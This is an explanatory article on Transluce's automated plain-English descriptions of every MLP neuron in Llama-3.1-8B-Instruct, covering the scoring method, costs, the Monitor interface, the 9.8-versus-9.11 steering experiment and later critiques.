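# Transluce's automated descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its case for studying neurons

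## Neurons, learned features and earlier automatic descriptions

On 23 October 2024, Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, published a short plain-English description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. The model has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Language models wrote all the descriptions, one of which reads "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", followed by a few sample words. Dami Choi, Vincent Huang, Kevin Meng, Daniel Johnson, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann described the method in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). The founders' letter, *Introducing Transluce*, presented the descriptions as one of three demonstrations. The other two were an interface for inspecting and steering the model and an agent that searches other models for behaviours a user specifies.

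Transluce's work belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. Researchers had long studied single neurons by hand, which is slow. By 2024 much of the field had also stopped thinking it made sense to describe individual neurons.

### The neuron in a Llama model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a state for each token, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. Every layer adds to this state twice. First an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token's state on its own. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the state after layer i as r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where a is the attention block's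 output and m is the MLP block's. The model uses the state after the last layer to compute a score for each possible next token.

The neurons sit inside the MLP block. Write z for the token's state just before the block. A neuron's activation is then a single number at each token:

activation = SiLU(w₁·z) × (w₂·z)

Here w₁ and w₂ are two lists of that neuron's weights, which stay fixed after training, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The formula leaves out an earlier step in which the model rescales z. SiLU is the function x·σ(x), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. SiLU(x) is almost equal to x when x is large and positive, and it never drops below about −0.28 when x is negative. The first factor therefore works as a gate on the second, and engineers call this design a gated MLP.

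Since the gate is either positive or close to zero, the second factor, w₂·z, determines the sign of any sizeable activation. If w₁·z is 3, the gate is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when w₂·z is 2 and about −5.7 when w₂·z is −2. If w₁·z is −3, the gate is about −0.14, and the activation is close to zero for both values of w₂·z.

The sign of a neuron's activation, called its polarity, matters because different inputs produce each sign. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out that a strongly active neuron is approximately the product of its two factors, g and u. Since gu = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²], the product is large and positive when z lies along w₁ + w₂, and large and negative when z lies along w₁ − w₂. These two directions are roughly perpendicular, and they treat every neuron as two units, one per sign. Choi and colleagues also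 describe the positive and negative sides separately, though they found that the two are often related. For example, one neuron activates most positively on text about the eastern Sierra and east-coast beers, and most negatively on text about Portland, Puget Sound and new homes in Washington State.

Each neuron has one more fixed list of weights, as long as the state. The neuron multiplies this vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds the vector reversed. The block's output is the sum of all 14,336 neurons' contributions. Setting a neuron's activation by hand changes what every later layer receives, which makes it possible to steer a model through its neurons.

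### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes them hard to describe. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. No short phrase describes all four, and someone who sees the neuron fire learns little about which of them is present.

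One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of several neurons. This depends on most concepts being rare. For example, Korean text and an HTTP request seldom occur at the same token, so they can share a neuron with little interference, and the other neurons active at that moment show which of the two is present.

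Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, but superposition is only one possible cause. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still mixed concepts. Their toy calculation shows why. It assumes a single on-off neuron and four equally common concepts that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first concept, the model gets that case right and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two concepts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours a neuron that responds to two concepts. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other causes, including concepts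 whose directions are at right angles to one another but not aligned with individual neurons.

The field's main response was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activations in other units. Its input is the list x of activations at one token. An encoder turns x into a list f, usually a much longer one:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

where Wₑ, b_d and bₑ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the input as x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ, with one fixed direction dᵢ for each entry of f. Training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction and at the same time penalises activity in f, so that only a few entries are above zero for any token. Most researchers reserve the word "feature" for these learned units. Choi and colleagues use it more widely, for any function from a model's internal state to a number, which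 makes a neuron's activation a feature too.

Bricken and colleagues' case of Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their model's training tokens, is the clearest example of an SAE finding something that is hard to see in individual neurons. Only one of the model's 512 neurons had any Arabic among its twenty strongest examples, and it had just one such example. However, the SAE learned a unit for which Arabic makes up 81% of the activating tokens and 98% of the strongly activating ones. That unit draws on many neurons, 27 of them with a weight of at least 0.1. The neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

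Learning these units takes a lot of computation. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion data points to study one layer of one very small model, and tried sizes from 512 to 131,072 units. Following a larger model through its training would mean repeating such work many times. The units also reconstruct the model's activations only approximately. Arora and colleagues object that this leaves an error term, the part of the activations that no learned unit accounts for and that has no interpretation of its own. Transluce avoided both problems by describing the neurons themselves. That was a minority choice in 2024, and in October 2026 Shabalin and Piotrowski still called polysemanticity the standard obstacle to work on neurons, though their paper argues that neurons are a better unit than most researchers assume.

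### Explain, simulate, score

Transluce took its basic procedure from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. That model is much smaller and older than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. In the procedure, an explainer model writes descriptions of the neurons in the model under study, called the subject, and a simulator model tests those descriptions. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator.

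*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, the team kept the five excerpts with the highest peak activations and gave them to the explainer as a list of tokens with their activations. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the team first set negative activations to zero and converted the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. This discarded little information in GPT-2, whose neurons have no second factor and whose activations hardly go below zero. In a Llama model, the same step would discard the negative side of each neuron's activations.

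The explainer wrote a short phrase based on the five excerpts. The simulator then received the phrase and some new text, without the real activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token. Each prediction was the average of the eleven possible whole numbers, weighted by the probability the simulator gave to each.

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. With aₜ for the real activation at token t, pₜ for the predicted one, and a bar for the mean,

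r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(pₜ − p̄)²]

The sums run over all tokens in all the test excerpts, pooled together. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation to it.

In an example with invented numbers, a neuron has the description "days of the week" and the sentence is "The meeting is on Monday morning". The real and predicted activations both have a mean of 2.

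| Token | Real | Predicted | Real minus mean | Predicted minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| meeting | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| is | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| on | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Monday | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| morning | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The products add up to 54. The squared differences add up to 48 for the real activations and 66 for the predicted ones, so the score is 54 / √(48 × 66), or about 0.96. If the description had been "office life" and the simulator had predicted 9 for "meeting" and 0 for "Monday", the products would have added up to 0, giving a score of 0. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale.

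By this measure most of GPT-4's descriptions were poor. The average score was 0.151, which Choi and colleagues quote for comparison with their own. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 but said most of these were not very interesting. Scores also fell from the early layers to the late ones, according to a reanalysis of the data in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that scores were also lower when the model being described was larger, a discouraging result for anyone hoping to apply the method to a modern system.

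It is hard to tell from the average score how much of the problem was GPT-4's explanations and how much was the neurons themselves. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, which suggests that GPT-4 was part of the problem. Another OpenAI experiment suggests that the neurons were too. The team adjusted a combination of neurons step by step until its activity fitted its explanation. In layer 10, Atkinson and Feucht report, such combinations reached an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. Some of that gain comes from optimising the score itself, but the gap is wide and is what one would expect if the model's concepts are spread across neurons.

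The score measures whether a description predicts when a neuron is active, but it doesn't directly measure how the neuron affects the model's output. OpenAI had a more direct test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs. To calculate the score for this test, OpenAI divided the resulting change in the model's predictions by the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average, then subtracted that ratio from 1. The test took a lot of compute, so the team used the correlation instead after finding that it tracked the more direct score reasonably well.

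Huang, Geiger and colleagues then tested the highest-scoring descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They randomly chose 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8 and tested each on new sentences. The neurons fired on only 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the phrases on which the neurons fired. The researchers also swapped neurons' values between pairs of inputs, such as sentences of the form "The year after 2023 is", and found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions to the model's answers.

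A description can fail this badly and still score well because the score uses only five excerpts on which the neuron is most active and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake doesn't lower the score unless one of the random excerpts contains "2001", which is unlikely. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, draws the same conclusion from a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad but can still score highly.

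With this mix of top and random excerpts, predictions can also score well without using a description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, re-examined OpenAI's files for 400 of the neurons, in which the five top excerpts always come first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none elsewhere scores 0.227, while GPT-4's simulator, which is given the description, scores 0.160. Chen picked the rule after looking at the data, which somewhat inflates its score. Even so, a simulator can get a good part of its score by telling top excerpts from random ones, without locating the tokens on which the neuron fires. Choi and colleagues kept both the correlation and the mix of excerpts, so the objection also applies to their scores.

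## How Transluce writes and selects a description

Transluce kept OpenAI's score but changed most of the rest of the procedure because the job was much bigger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 50% more neurons than GPT-2 XL, and each neuron needs two descriptions, one for each polarity, for a total of 917,504. Transluce also wanted to choose each description from 25 candidates, which meant writing and scoring about 23 million. Choi and colleagues made this feasible by fine-tuning small models to do the work of large ones.

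### Collecting exemplars

An exemplar is a text excerpt on which a neuron reaches one of its most extreme activations. To find exemplars, Transluce ran the model on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and on a 10-billion-token part of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned from web text before Meta tuned it for chat, so its neurons might respond to either kind of writing.

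Each sequence is up to 95 tokens long and starts with the standard 30-token opening of a Llama chat, which contains little besides two dates. The rest is the beginning of a real conversation in LMSYS sequences, or 65 consecutive tokens from one document in FineWeb sequences. The model therefore processes the web text as if a user had typed it. The team ranked the sequences twice for each neuron, by its highest activation at any token and by its most negative, so every neuron has two sets of exemplars.

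The team divided the text into equal training, validation and test parts. The explainer is given exemplars only from the training part, and the simulator scores the explainer's descriptions on the validation part. A description that only lists words from the training exemplars will score badly unless the neuron responds to the same words in the validation text. The team kept the test part for final checks.

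### Writing candidates and keeping the best

The explainer receives 10 to 20 exemplars in one prompt. Choi and colleagues found that language models had trouble with OpenAI's lists of tokens and activations, which break up the text, so they left the text whole and put double braces around the strongly activating tokens, as in "The meeting is on {{Monday}} morning". The threshold for the braces varies so that at least three tokens always have them. With braces, however, the explainer can no longer tell a very strong activation from a fairly strong one. Lee and colleagues had already found that a more natural prompt gave better explanations of neurons with much less computation.

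The prompt for an explainer without fine-tuning also contains one solved example. The team drew it from 19 "neuron puzzles" that OpenAI wrote, each with exemplars and a known correct description.

The same explainer can produce very different descriptions of one neuron, so Choi and colleagues used best-of-k sampling. They asked for k candidates, scored each one and kept the one with the highest score. To get more variety, they changed the solved example and the number and choice of exemplars between requests.

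Neuron 8883 in layer 31, the last layer when counting from zero, is a good illustration. Its positive exemplars include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian sentence about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. They have no topic in common. However, the notice contains "ABLE", the Russian sentence "наборов" and the Italian one "stabilito", all of which have an *a* followed by a *b*. The explainer produced these five candidates, shortened here:

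| Candidate description | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Stability, reliability or the quality of something | 0.08 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |

The candidate about stability describes a pattern of spelling as if it were a pattern of meaning, and the two about technical text are too vague to predict anything. The five scores average 0.25, so taking the first candidate would probably have given a useless description. If one candidate in five is good, as here, the chance that a sample of 25 contains no good ones is less than 0.4%.

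### Why the test includes random text

The simulator scores each candidate on 25 excerpts from the validation part: 20 top exemplars and five chosen at random. The random excerpts lower the scores of descriptions that are too broad. For example, "technical terms" might pick out the right tokens in every top exemplar of a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning. But in a random excerpt about plumbing, it would predict activity where the neuron has none, and the correlation would fall.

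The penalty is fairly small, though. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, excerpts are 100 tokens long, and the neuron is on at 10 tokens in each top exemplar and at none in the random text. A broad description that predicts the top exemplars perfectly, but wrongly predicts 10 active tokens in each random excerpt, still scores 0.88. With OpenAI's mix of five top and five random excerpts, it would score 0.69. Best-of-k can therefore choose a description that is too broad when no precise one is available, or when the precise one is slightly wrong about the top exemplars.

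### A small simulator

Choi and colleagues found OpenAI's simulation method too slow. It prompts a large model, because smaller ones can't do the task from instructions alone, and the prompt is long because it needs a separator and a placeholder for every token of the excerpt. The method also requires the probabilities the model gives to the numbers 0 to 10, which most commercial models don't provide.

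The team instead fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the simulator. Its input is a description followed by an excerpt, with no instructions or solved examples. One training case pairs the description "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" with the text "Submissions are due September 1st". At each position, the simulator predicts the neuron's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next token as a language model normally would. One pass through the model gives predictions for the whole excerpt.

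Training a simulator requires accurate descriptions, but the team needed a simulator to find out which descriptions were accurate. It solved this problem by training twice:

- For the first simulator, the team took 2,000 random neurons and paired each validation excerpt with a randomly chosen candidate, good or bad. Both polarities and 25 excerpts per polarity, along with 109 extra neurons described below, gave about 105,000 training cases.
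- The team then used this simulator to rank the candidates for 2,000 new neurons. It trained the final simulator on the winning descriptions, with five excerpts for each.

The 109 extra neurons had candidate descriptions that mentioned the chat format's special markers, such as the one that opens a conversation. The simulator couldn't score these descriptions at first, because it processed a marker named in a description as a real marker. The team added four tokens to the simulator's vocabulary to stand in for the markers.

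The simulator gives one number per token, so it has to split text into tokens exactly as the subject model does. Transluce's *Neuron Descriptions Generation*, the guide to the code, says the pipeline works on another model only if that model and the simulator share a tokenizer. A researcher would have to train a new simulator for a model with a different tokenizer.

### Distilling the explainer

Distillation here means fine-tuning an explainer on the best descriptions that an earlier explainer produced. Choi and colleagues did this twice.

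Transluce first had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, write 50 candidate descriptions for each polarity of 2,000 random neurons. Transluce then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write the winning candidates directly from the exemplars, without a solved example in the prompt. The fine-tuning required 200,000 candidates, less than 1% of the number Transluce later sampled for all of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

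A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions in the released database. It produced 25 candidates for each polarity of every neuron, and the team kept the highest-scoring one.

Next, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the database descriptions of 8,000 neurons. The resulting explainer scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, even though it had learned from that model's descriptions. Transluce released the Llama explainer but used GPT-4o-mini for the database because GPT-4o-mini was faster in practice. It ran on OpenAI's servers, while the number of GPUs limited the Llama explainer's speed.

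### What each choice contributed

Choi and colleagues measured how the average score of the winning description grows with k, using GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning on 2,000 random neurons. The scores follow a power law that levels off towards a ceiling, which has the form

score(k) = a − b·k^(−c)

where a is the ceiling and b and c are positive constants. The curve they fitted to values of k up to 25 correctly predicted the scores from 26 to 50. Most of the gain comes from the first few extra candidates. If c were ½, for instance, each halving of the distance to the ceiling would take four times as many candidates.

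Distillation reduces the number of candidate descriptions needed. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 candidates to match the score that the fine-tuned version reaches with 50. The fine-tuned model also has a higher estimated maximum score, based on a curve fitted to the results. Passing the descriptions on to Llama raised scores again, but by much less.

The team also tested the explainer's prompt, again with GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning. Descriptions scored worse when the prompt used OpenAI's list of tokens and activations than when it used text with braces. This comparison favours braces because the simulator had trained on descriptions written from text with braces, so the team repeated it on 100 neurons with a large model that simulated from instructions. Braces scored better again. Even with OpenAI's format, the scores were well above OpenAI's average of 0.151, so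 the new prompt can't account for the whole improvement. Choi and colleagues point out that the subject model and the source of the exemplars had also changed.

Two common ways of improving a prompt lowered the score instead. Adding more solved examples did so at every value of k. Choi and colleagues suspect that extra examples make the candidates more alike, but they admit that this doesn't explain the drop at k = 1, where there is only one candidate. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the explainer writes out its reasoning before the description, also lowered the score, and again they suspect a loss of variety. They had only two solved examples for that prompt, instead of the usual pool of 19, which may itself have reduced the variety.

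### Cost and release

Writing the candidate descriptions for the database took 50.8 billion input tokens and 595 million output tokens, or about 2,200 and 26 per candidate, and cost $15,951. Scoring them took 2,891 GPU hours and cost $5,174; the simulator took less than half a second per candidate. The total of $21,125 comes to about 4.6 cents for each of the 458,752 neurons, or 2.3 cents for each of a neuron's two descriptions.

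That figure doesn't include computing the exemplars. Transluce says this takes about 64 hours on two A100 GPUs, which would add around $230 at the hourly rate the team paid for scoring. The figure also excludes fine-tuning the models and the researchers' time. A group describing a model with a different tokenizer would have to pay for more of this work than one that could reuse Transluce's simulator.

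Transluce released nearly everything another group would need to repeat the work:

- the database of descriptions
- the exemplars, which take up 427 gigabytes
- the weights of the Llama explainer, Transluce's *llama_8b_explainer*, and of the simulator, Transluce's *llama_8b_simulator*, both under the permissive MIT licence
- the code for computing exemplars and for writing and scoring descriptions, in Transluce's *observatory* (2024), which also contains the code for the Monitor interface.

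The guide listed the code for fine-tuning a simulator as still to come. It also explains how to adapt the pipeline to other units, such as those of a sparse autoencoder, by changing the function that computes activations.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, also used the released models to describe groups of neurons that work together in a circuit. They put braces around the input tokens that contributed most to a group's activation, which may come long before the token where the neurons are active. The format is the same as for single neurons, so both models worked without further training. On eight groups involved in naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the best of 20 descriptions from the explainer scored 0.774 on average, compared with 0.779 for an expert's descriptions.

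### Explainers that take the vector itself

The 2024 explainer receives only text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's weights. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), first posted in November 2025, researchers from Transluce and MIT removed this text from the explainer's input. They worked with directions in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, the version without chat tuning. A direction is a list of numbers v, and its activation at a token is the dot product of v with the token's state. The researchers inserted v into a question where the model would normally receive a word, and fine-tuned the model to answer by describing the text that activates v.

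The training directions came from sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 units per layer. Neuronpedia, a website that collects such units, already had descriptions of them, which served as the correct answers. Li and colleagues tested the explainers on 1,550 other units. A language model rated how close each new description was to Neuronpedia's, from 0 to 1, and a simulator trained with the 2024 method gave each new description a simulation score.

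| Source of the description | Judge's rating | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.451 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.770 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.703 | 0.406 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not fine-tuned | 0.401 | 0.364 |
| Copied from the most similar training unit | 0.585 | 0.337 |
| Neuronpedia | 1 | 0.433 |

The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher on simulation than the Neuronpedia descriptions it was trained on. In 2024, the Llama explainer similarly outperformed GPT-4o-mini. Noise in the training descriptions is a likely reason, because a model trained on many of them can learn the general pattern without repeating each mistake. For example, Neuronpedia describes one unit as responding to technical terms about computational processes, although it is active on phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as responding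 to comparisons and contrasts.

The table only partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that a model explains its own internals better than other models can, because Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture, did just as well. The researchers themselves attribute the advantage to similar activations. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model in the same family, was rated only 0.639 when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the smaller model's vectors into its own format, and 0.741 when the researchers trained the conversion beforehand.

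This approach needs far fewer descriptions to learn from. With 1,024 units per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 80% of its final simulation score, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% of its own. The explainer also works on a token's entire state, without anyone having to collect exemplars first. A later paper, *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trains only an adapter of a few thousand numbers, which feeds the vectors back into the unchanged model.

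Exemplars are still needed to produce the descriptions used to train such explainers. The method may also be hard to apply to MLP neurons. In early experiments by Li and colleagues, the explainers did poorly at describing features from parts of the model other than the residual stream. Li and colleagues suspect that a vector has to be inserted into the explainer at the same kind of location it was taken from.

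## How well the descriptions work: score tests and the Monitor interface

### A comparison with a human expert

Choi and colleagues judged the descriptions by comparing them with a person's. Four experts first described several random neurons. The expert whose descriptions scored consistently higher, a co-author of the write-up, then described one polarity of each of 100 random neurons from across the model. This annotator saw the same exemplars as the explainer but none of its descriptions. The work took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, describing both polarities of every neuron in the model would take about 55,000 hours.

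The annotator wrote three drafts per neuron on average, and could score a draft with the simulator and then revise it. The explainer wrote 25 per neuron. For both, the team picked the draft with the highest validation score and scored it again on the test text, which they had not used to choose it. The automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

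As in the test of prompt formats, the simulator may have favoured the style of the descriptions it was trained on. Choi and colleagues therefore scored both sets again with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model that they prompted but did not fine-tune. The automated descriptions now averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34, and the automated description scored higher for 65 of the 100 neurons. The team expected lower scores from a simulator that wasn't trained for the task. The automated descriptions kept a smaller lead, so their similarity in style to the training descriptions can't easily explain all of the original lead.

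Even so, some of the lead probably comes from choosing among 25 drafts instead of three. The result is still useful for describing a whole model, since extra drafts from a small model cost very little, unlike those from an expert.

The evidence that Transluce's method beats earlier automated methods is weaker. Apart from the test of prompt formats, Choi and colleagues only plotted their scores beside OpenAI's. In most layers of GPT-2 XL the most common score was close to 0, while in Llama it was close to 0.5 or higher. The models and texts differed as well as the methods, so the plot can't show how much of the gap is due to the method. The team did not score descriptions of SAE features, so its results don't show whether neurons or SAE features are easier to describe.

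### Limits of the score

The quality of the descriptions varies a lot across the model. Average scores fall from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rise again, a pattern that holds for all three of Transluce's explainers. In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, the scores form two separate peaks, one for neurons with good descriptions and one for neurons with poor ones, so few neurons in these layers score near the average.

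The scores in the database are also slightly too high, because the team calculated them on the same validation text it used to choose the descriptions. For 100 random neurons, validation and test scores differed by 0.04 on average.

A more serious limit is that the score depends mostly on top exemplars. A high score is good evidence that a description fits a neuron's strongest activations, but weak evidence that it fits the moderate ones, which can matter just as much for a particular answer. Choi and colleagues report that neurons with a large influence on an output can have activations outside the top percentile, where their descriptions may not apply. They suggest also collecting exemplars from lower parts of the range.

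They also warn that fine-tuning may teach the simulator to link wording to activations in ways that mean nothing to people. Best-of-k would then select wording that helps the simulator predict activations, even if it gives a reader little help. The human comparison doesn't rule this out, because simulators scored both sets of descriptions and nobody measured how well people could predict a neuron's activity from them. Human-written and automated descriptions did tend to score high on the same neurons, which suggests that the same neurons were difficult for the simulator and the annotator. A direct remedy would be to train the simulator to match predictions that people make from the descriptions.

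### Neurons that need several descriptions

One short description may not be enough for a neuron that responds to several things. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) propose giving each neuron a set of descriptions. Their system uses GPT-4o to draft broad explanations from a neuron's exemplars and split them into single conditions, such as "the symbol # marks the start of a comment in Python code". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each remaining condition for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round and using a simulator's scores as feedback.

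On average, this procedure found 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two other small models. Revision raised the average score in Llama by about 0.05 over the system's own unrevised descriptions, but Liu and colleagues compared their system with Transluce's method only through examples.

Those examples also suggest that the count of groups overstates how many unrelated things a neuron responds to. Transluce's method described one neuron in layer 5 as responding to the names of certain US cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gave the same neuron three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and broader versions of one idea. The sample is also unusual, since it consists of the 200 most frequently active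 neurons in each of four layers, and such neurons may well have more varied triggers than most.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, got a much lower count in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer, larger model. They grouped a neuron's activations by the computation it takes part in, instead of by the topic of the text, and found that most neurons have one such role or one far more important than the rest. How many descriptions a neuron needs therefore depends partly on what the descriptions are for.

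### Inside Monitor

Transluce mainly used the descriptions in its Monitor interface. The user chats with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and can then inspect the neurons involved in a chosen part of the conversation. A neuron viewer lists these neurons with their descriptions, and the user can rank them in two ways.

In activation mode, Monitor ranks neurons by how strongly they fired relative to their usual range, because some neurons have much larger activations than others. This mode is useful for finding which concepts are present, but a strongly active neuron may not affect the answer.

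Attribution mode ranks neurons by their estimated effect on a particular output token:

attribution = a × ∂(log p)/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation, p is the probability the model gives to the chosen token, and the second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which log p changes as a changes. Suppose the activation is 2 and the gradient is 0.3. The attribution is 0.6, which means that setting the neuron to zero should lower log p by about 0.6 and so cut the token's probability by about 45%. This would be exact if log p changed at a constant rate as the activation fell from 2 to 0. In a real model the rate varies, so attribution is only an estimate. Its advantage is speed: one backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every neuron, while switching neurons off one at a time would take 458,752 separate runs.

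A long list of neurons is hard to read even with good descriptions, so Monitor also has an "AI linter", named after the programs that check code for likely mistakes. It groups related neurons in four steps, which Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) set out in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*:

1. GPT-4o-mini shortens each neuron's description.
2. An embedding model turns each shortened description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists.
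3. A clustering algorithm groups descriptions whose lists are close together.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes a title for each group and rates how similar its members are, from 1 to 7.

The linter groups neurons using only their descriptions, so any mistake in the descriptions carries over into the groups. No step checks a group's title against the neurons' activations. In early trials, Choi and colleagues found that the linter sometimes failed to produce informative groups, and they suggested letting users guide it towards the concepts they care about.

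To steer the model, the user types a phrase such as "Bible verses". Monitor finds neurons whose descriptions match, and the user sets those neurons to a fixed value. Zero switches them off, and a large value makes them act as if they had fired strongly.

### The 9.8 and 9.11 experiment

Transluce's best-documented use of Monitor was to investigate why the model often makes the familiar mistake of saying 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Transluce found neurons whose descriptions mentioned the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. These suggested a reason for the error, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8 and September 11 comes after September 8.

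Transluce tested the idea on 1,280 number comparisons. The unmodified model got 55% of them right, little better than guessing. Setting 500 "Bible verse" neurons (about 0.1% of the model's neurons) to zero raised accuracy to 76%, while setting random neurons to zero gave between 54% and 57%. Transluce also tried a combined set of neurons, which gave slightly higher accuracy, reported as 79% in one part of the write-up and 77% in another.

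A rise of 21 points on so many comparisons is far too large to be chance, so these neurons do contribute to the error, though the reason is less certain. The model may be treating the numbers as chapter and verse. But Choi and colleagues note that "Bible" neurons also activate on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggest superposition as a possible cause. If so, the neurons might also help process numbers or ordering in general, and the description might mention only the Bible because verses activate them most strongly.

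Switching off random neurons doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because many of those neurons may be inactive when the model compares numbers. A stricter control would switch off 500 neurons that are just as active on these questions but have unrelated descriptions. Transluce also cautioned that it may have overfitted the intervention to this task, in which case the gain would be smaller on other questions.

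Transluce also gave two smaller demonstrations. In one, it used Monitor to look for knowledge about the security researcher Nicholas Carlini that the model did not give in its ordinary answer. In the other, it used steering to change what the model wrote about two characters, Alice and Bob.

### What a neuron detects and what it adds

The main criticism of the descriptions is that they cover only what makes a neuron fire. Steering depends on the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, and the effect of that vector can differ considerably from what the description suggests. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active on text about business and finance and makes the model more likely to write about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics,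 but someone who amplified the unit to get more business writing would be surprised by the result.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested both halves on 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer, using the descriptions from Transluce's database. For the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passed if the first five produced higher activations on average. Transluce's descriptions passed 89.8% of the time, the best result of any method tested, compared with 85.6% for descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same activation data without Transluce's selection among candidates. This supports Transluce's choice of best-of-k without relying on its simulator. However, even a vague description can pass if it is roughly on the right subject.

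For the output test, the researchers fixed a neuron at a high activation while the model continued short openings such as "I think". They did the same with two other random neurons. A judge model then read the description and the three sets of text, and had to pick the set produced with the described neuron. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

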